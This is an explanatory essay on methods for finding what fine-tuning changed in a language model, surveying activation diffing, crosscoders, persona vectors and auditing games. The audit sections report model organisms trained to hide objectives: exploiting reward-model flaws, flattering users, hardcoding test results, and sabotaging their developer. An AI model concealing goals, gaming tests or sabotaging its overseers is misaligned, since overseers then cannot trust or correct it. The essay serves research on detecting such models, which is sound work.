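In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this with models they had trained to give biased medical answers. One model chose the more aggressive treatment for young patients in about 72% of test cases. It did so about as often when q was 0.8, but the rate fell below the researchers' threshold for a successfully planted bias when q was 0.6 or less. Lowering q also restored most of the accuracy on general medical questions that the model had lost in training. The behaviour was therefore not proportional to the size of the weight change, and nobody could have learned this from the weights without running the model.

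### Comparing activations

A developer can learn more by running both models on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that needs no access to the training data.

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. In a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the passages.
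3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

For a small cake model, the most likely word in the translation was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%. When the researchers added the difference to the activations and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "Cake Baking Method".

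An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also ask both models five questions. It guessed that the cake model's training had covered technical culinary instruction, which earned a grade of 3 out of 5. A grade of 2 means identifying the topic, and higher grades require specific facts. Across 33 models with various planted changes, the agent identified at least the broad topic for 91%. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

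To check that the fine-tuned model was using the difference, the researchers set its activations along that direction back to their original values. This raised the loss on the false documents much more than doing the same along comparison directions. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models they tested. This suggests that the trace is a kind of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowered the training loss.

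Averaging can reveal only a constant shift like this one. If training changed the activations on one passage in a thousand, averaging would shrink that change a thousandfold. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

The researchers also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one unrelated document for every ten false ones weakened it considerably. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found a less consistent effect. They used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on eight pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained with unrelated data and the other without. Adding the unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two pairs, more accurate in two, and little different in the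 other four.

Szablewski and colleagues matched their models on the strength of the planted behaviour. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a Llama model, so some of the lost trace may be due to weaker learning. The two groups also used different tools, which could explain the rest.

### One dictionary for both models

The average difference at a given token is a single direction, so it lumps together everything that changed. A *crosscoder* separates the changes into features. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes one list of feature values, z, from both models' activations and sets nearly all of the values to zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from the same list, using a separate dictionary of directions for each model:

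original activations ≈ D₀z

fine-tuned activations ≈ D₁z

Each feature therefore has two directions, and their lengths indicate which model uses it. A common measure is

length in fine-tuned model / (length in original model + length in fine-tuned model)

If both lengths are 1, the result is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the lengths are 0.2 in the original model and 1.8 in the fine-tuned one, the result is 0.9, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

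Crosscoders also work on models with different architectures, whose weights a developer can't subtract. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found that standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns by reducing its average error, so training favours frequent features that both models share. A feature that cuts the error by 1 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.001, while a feature that cuts it by 0.1 on every token lowers the average by 0.1.

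Their version adds a loss for failing to reproduce the difference between the models:

‖(fine-tuned activations − original activations) − (D₁ − D₀)z‖²

Only features reserved for differences can reduce this loss. The training data also include each model's answers to ordinary prompts, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often.

In a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes, the text that most strongly activated one notable feature mentioned cakes, butter, eggs and the number 450. The original model normally denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. The feature is much more specific than "culinary instruction". The crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning documents, which a developer inspecting someone else's model may not have, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving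 them out made no qualitative difference.

Their crosscoder found a feature that influenced the planted behaviour in each of the ten models they tested. Earlier versions succeeded on four to six of the models and failed on the cake model. The result was weakest for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Adding the feature to the original model mostly made it talk about animals in general.

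Kassem and colleagues ran their method on two identical copies of a model to check whether it would find differences where none exist. The length measure stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every reserved feature, and no feature passed their other tests. This control is useful but easy to pass. Comparing two models fine-tuned on equally harmless data would show how often the method mistakes an unimportant difference for an important one.

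Before using more complex methods, developers should also try having a language model describe in words how the models differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and that the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract.

A crosscoder also doesn't show how the model computes its new features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours depend on components working together across layers. To find those components in the cake model, a developer would still need to trace its circuits, for example with activation patching.

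### Following a direction through checkpoints

Comparing the first and last models doesn't show when a change happened. If the developer saved checkpoints, they can look for the same direction in each one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

An early checkpoint can't follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do. They repeated this with a harmless Alex and discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The remaining continuations gave them a persona vector, v, for evil. They tested it by adding it to the model's activations h as the model wrote:

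new h = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average size of the activations in that layer. Activations change in size during pretraining, so multiplying by μ keeps the relative strength of the push the same at every checkpoint for a given c.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait, and the humour direction was barely usable even at the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but this is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near 0. Directions from early checkpoints could also change the behaviour of the finished chat model.

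What a direction represents can change during training even if its label stays the same. In the text used to find the evil direction, sadism became more common as pretraining went on. A developer who searches old checkpoints only for the final direction could therefore miss an earlier form of the same trait.

The method can't determine exactly when a trait began, because a checkpoint has to produce coherent text before anyone can extract a direction from it. The main results also held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of its pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. So a direction found early in training won't necessarily affect the finished model.

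### Audits with planted changes

Researchers who know what a model learned can easily read it into their results. In an *auditing game*, one group plants a change and another group, which doesn't know what it is, has to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders.

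*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduces automated investigators, which Anthropic built because human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the investigators succeeded 42% of the time when Anthropic pooled the findings of several investigations.

Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests much broader. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most tests it had one additional tool.

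| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of its answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

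The three best tools prompted the model in unusual ways and didn't look inside it. One of them made the model write users' messages. A model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic invented users who said they worked there. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model, but it rarely did so by chatting with the model.

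Tools that used activations helped with some models. With a model sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in one of 16 runs and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, but generated prompts succeeded in 15. When the training had explicitly penalised confessions, tools that used activations did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

Even relevant evidence didn't always help the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to identify the cheating. A tool can therefore do well in a test of its output but add little to an investigation.

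These success rates are generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also checked for false alarms in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the test was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

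Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases about race, gender or age. They gave the auditor ten answers that showed the bias, then let it question the model and use tools. Racial bias was the easiest to identify and age bias the hardest. All three tools that used activations helped with race, but pushing the activations towards honesty made the auditor worse at identifying age bias. Questioning alone tended to work better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

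### How the training method affects the audit

The way researchers plant a change can make it unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues planted three behaviours in models: false facts about cake, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods for each. They matched the models for how often each showed the behaviour, but some were still far easier to inspect than others, and the ranking of the methods differed between behaviours. The cake facts were generally hard to detect.

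The researchers also trained a second set of models on answers written by the first. The activation oracle identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the second set. The rate was also lower, at 10.8%, when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the model's normal chat training instead of adding it afterwards. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may therefore be harder to find than most planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

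Training can also make simple questioning look less effective than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy. The original training had rewarded a bare "yes" or "no". One of these models gave no reasons when an auditor asked it to explain its decision, but a version that Wang and colleagues had retrained to follow the same rule did give reasons. Researchers should check that a model can still hold a normal conversation before concluding that a tool works better than questioning.

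### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a trained model can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, about 536 arrangements of logic gates fitted each circuit.

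One unit can fit several descriptions. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only activations above 1.5 count.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the units had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the procedure. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in all. All of these explanations were for a single network with fixed weights.

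Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable as long as the competing explanations agree about the cases that matter. A developer who wants to predict how a model will behave on new inputs needs to know whether the explanations agree about those inputs.

In the experiments, the problem got worse as the networks grew, which counts against another reply, that the networks are tiny and the problem might disappear in large ones. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem either.

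The best control is to write down the rival explanations and find an intervention for which they predict different results. Researchers should test this intervention in the whole network, because a circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the network relies on. They should also justify leaving the other components out of an explanation, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. If several explanations still fit the results, a claim to have found "the" mechanism is too strong.

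### Features in random networks

Researchers often judge a feature dictionary by whether its features have clear descriptions. A language model describes what seems to activate each feature, and a test then measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to features from language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at larger sizes.

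A random network can preserve patterns in its input even though it has learned nothing. If a word always enters the network as the same numbers, the activations will reflect that word even if the later weights are random. Consistent with this, features in random copies tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas.

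There is evidence that the dictionaries do capture something learned. *SAEBench* (2025) found that dictionaries from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random model on most tests that use known concepts, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. These results are compatible because clear descriptions are weak evidence of learning, weaker than results on tests with known concepts.

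Those better tests have problems too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network trained but restricted parts of the dictionary to random values. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 on detecting known concepts and 0.73 on making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, while ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72 on both. One of the restrictions still allowed each direction to turn up to 37° from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, such small gaps make it hard to argue that high scores prove a dictionary has found the model's own features.

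As controls, the developer should repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights and again with a partly random dictionary. For a claim about fine-tuning, the developer should also compare two identical models, as Kassem and colleagues did. Only the part of a score that exceeds these baselines counts as evidence.

### What explanations leave out

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce most of a model's activations and still miss most of its features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the common features, because missing a rare one adds little to the average error.

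The fourth type avoided this failure when every feature was equally common, recovering 99.9% of them. But features in real models differ greatly in how common they are, and nobody has a list of the true features to check against. A narrow fine-tune is likely to produce rare features, the kind that a dictionary misses.

The guard against this is to measure how much of the changed behaviour the explanation accounts for:

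share explained = (rate after fine-tuning − rate with the discovered change removed) / (rate after fine-tuning − rate before fine-tuning)

Suppose a model agrees with the false cake facts 5% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, and removing the discovered direction lowers the rate to 35%. The direction then explains 45 of the 75 percentage points, or 60% of the increase, which leaves 40% for changes the developer hasn't found. The test should cover all the false facts. Each model in *Narrow Finetuning* learned between 5 and 15 key facts, so an explanation tested only on the oven temperature could miss most of what the training taught.

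### A checklist for claims about what changed

Four questions help in judging a claim that someone has understood what training did to a model.

1. Did the investigators record a forecast beforehand? For the cake model, they might predict that one direction in a middle layer will account for at least half of its agreement with the false facts. Investigators who choose the layer, direction and measure after seeing the results can nearly always find something to report.
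2. Did the method beat simple baselines? These include questioning the model, having another language model compare its answers with the original's, and running the same analysis on identical models or random networks.
3. Does the result hold for a second training seed? Szablewski and colleagues trained their cake models with three different orderings of the data, and the inspection scores varied much less between orderings than between training methods. They didn't repeat this for the other two behaviours.
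4. Did an intervention confirm the cause? Removing the discovered change should make the fine-tuned model reject the false facts, and adding it to the original model should make that model accept them. An equally large change in a random direction should do neither.
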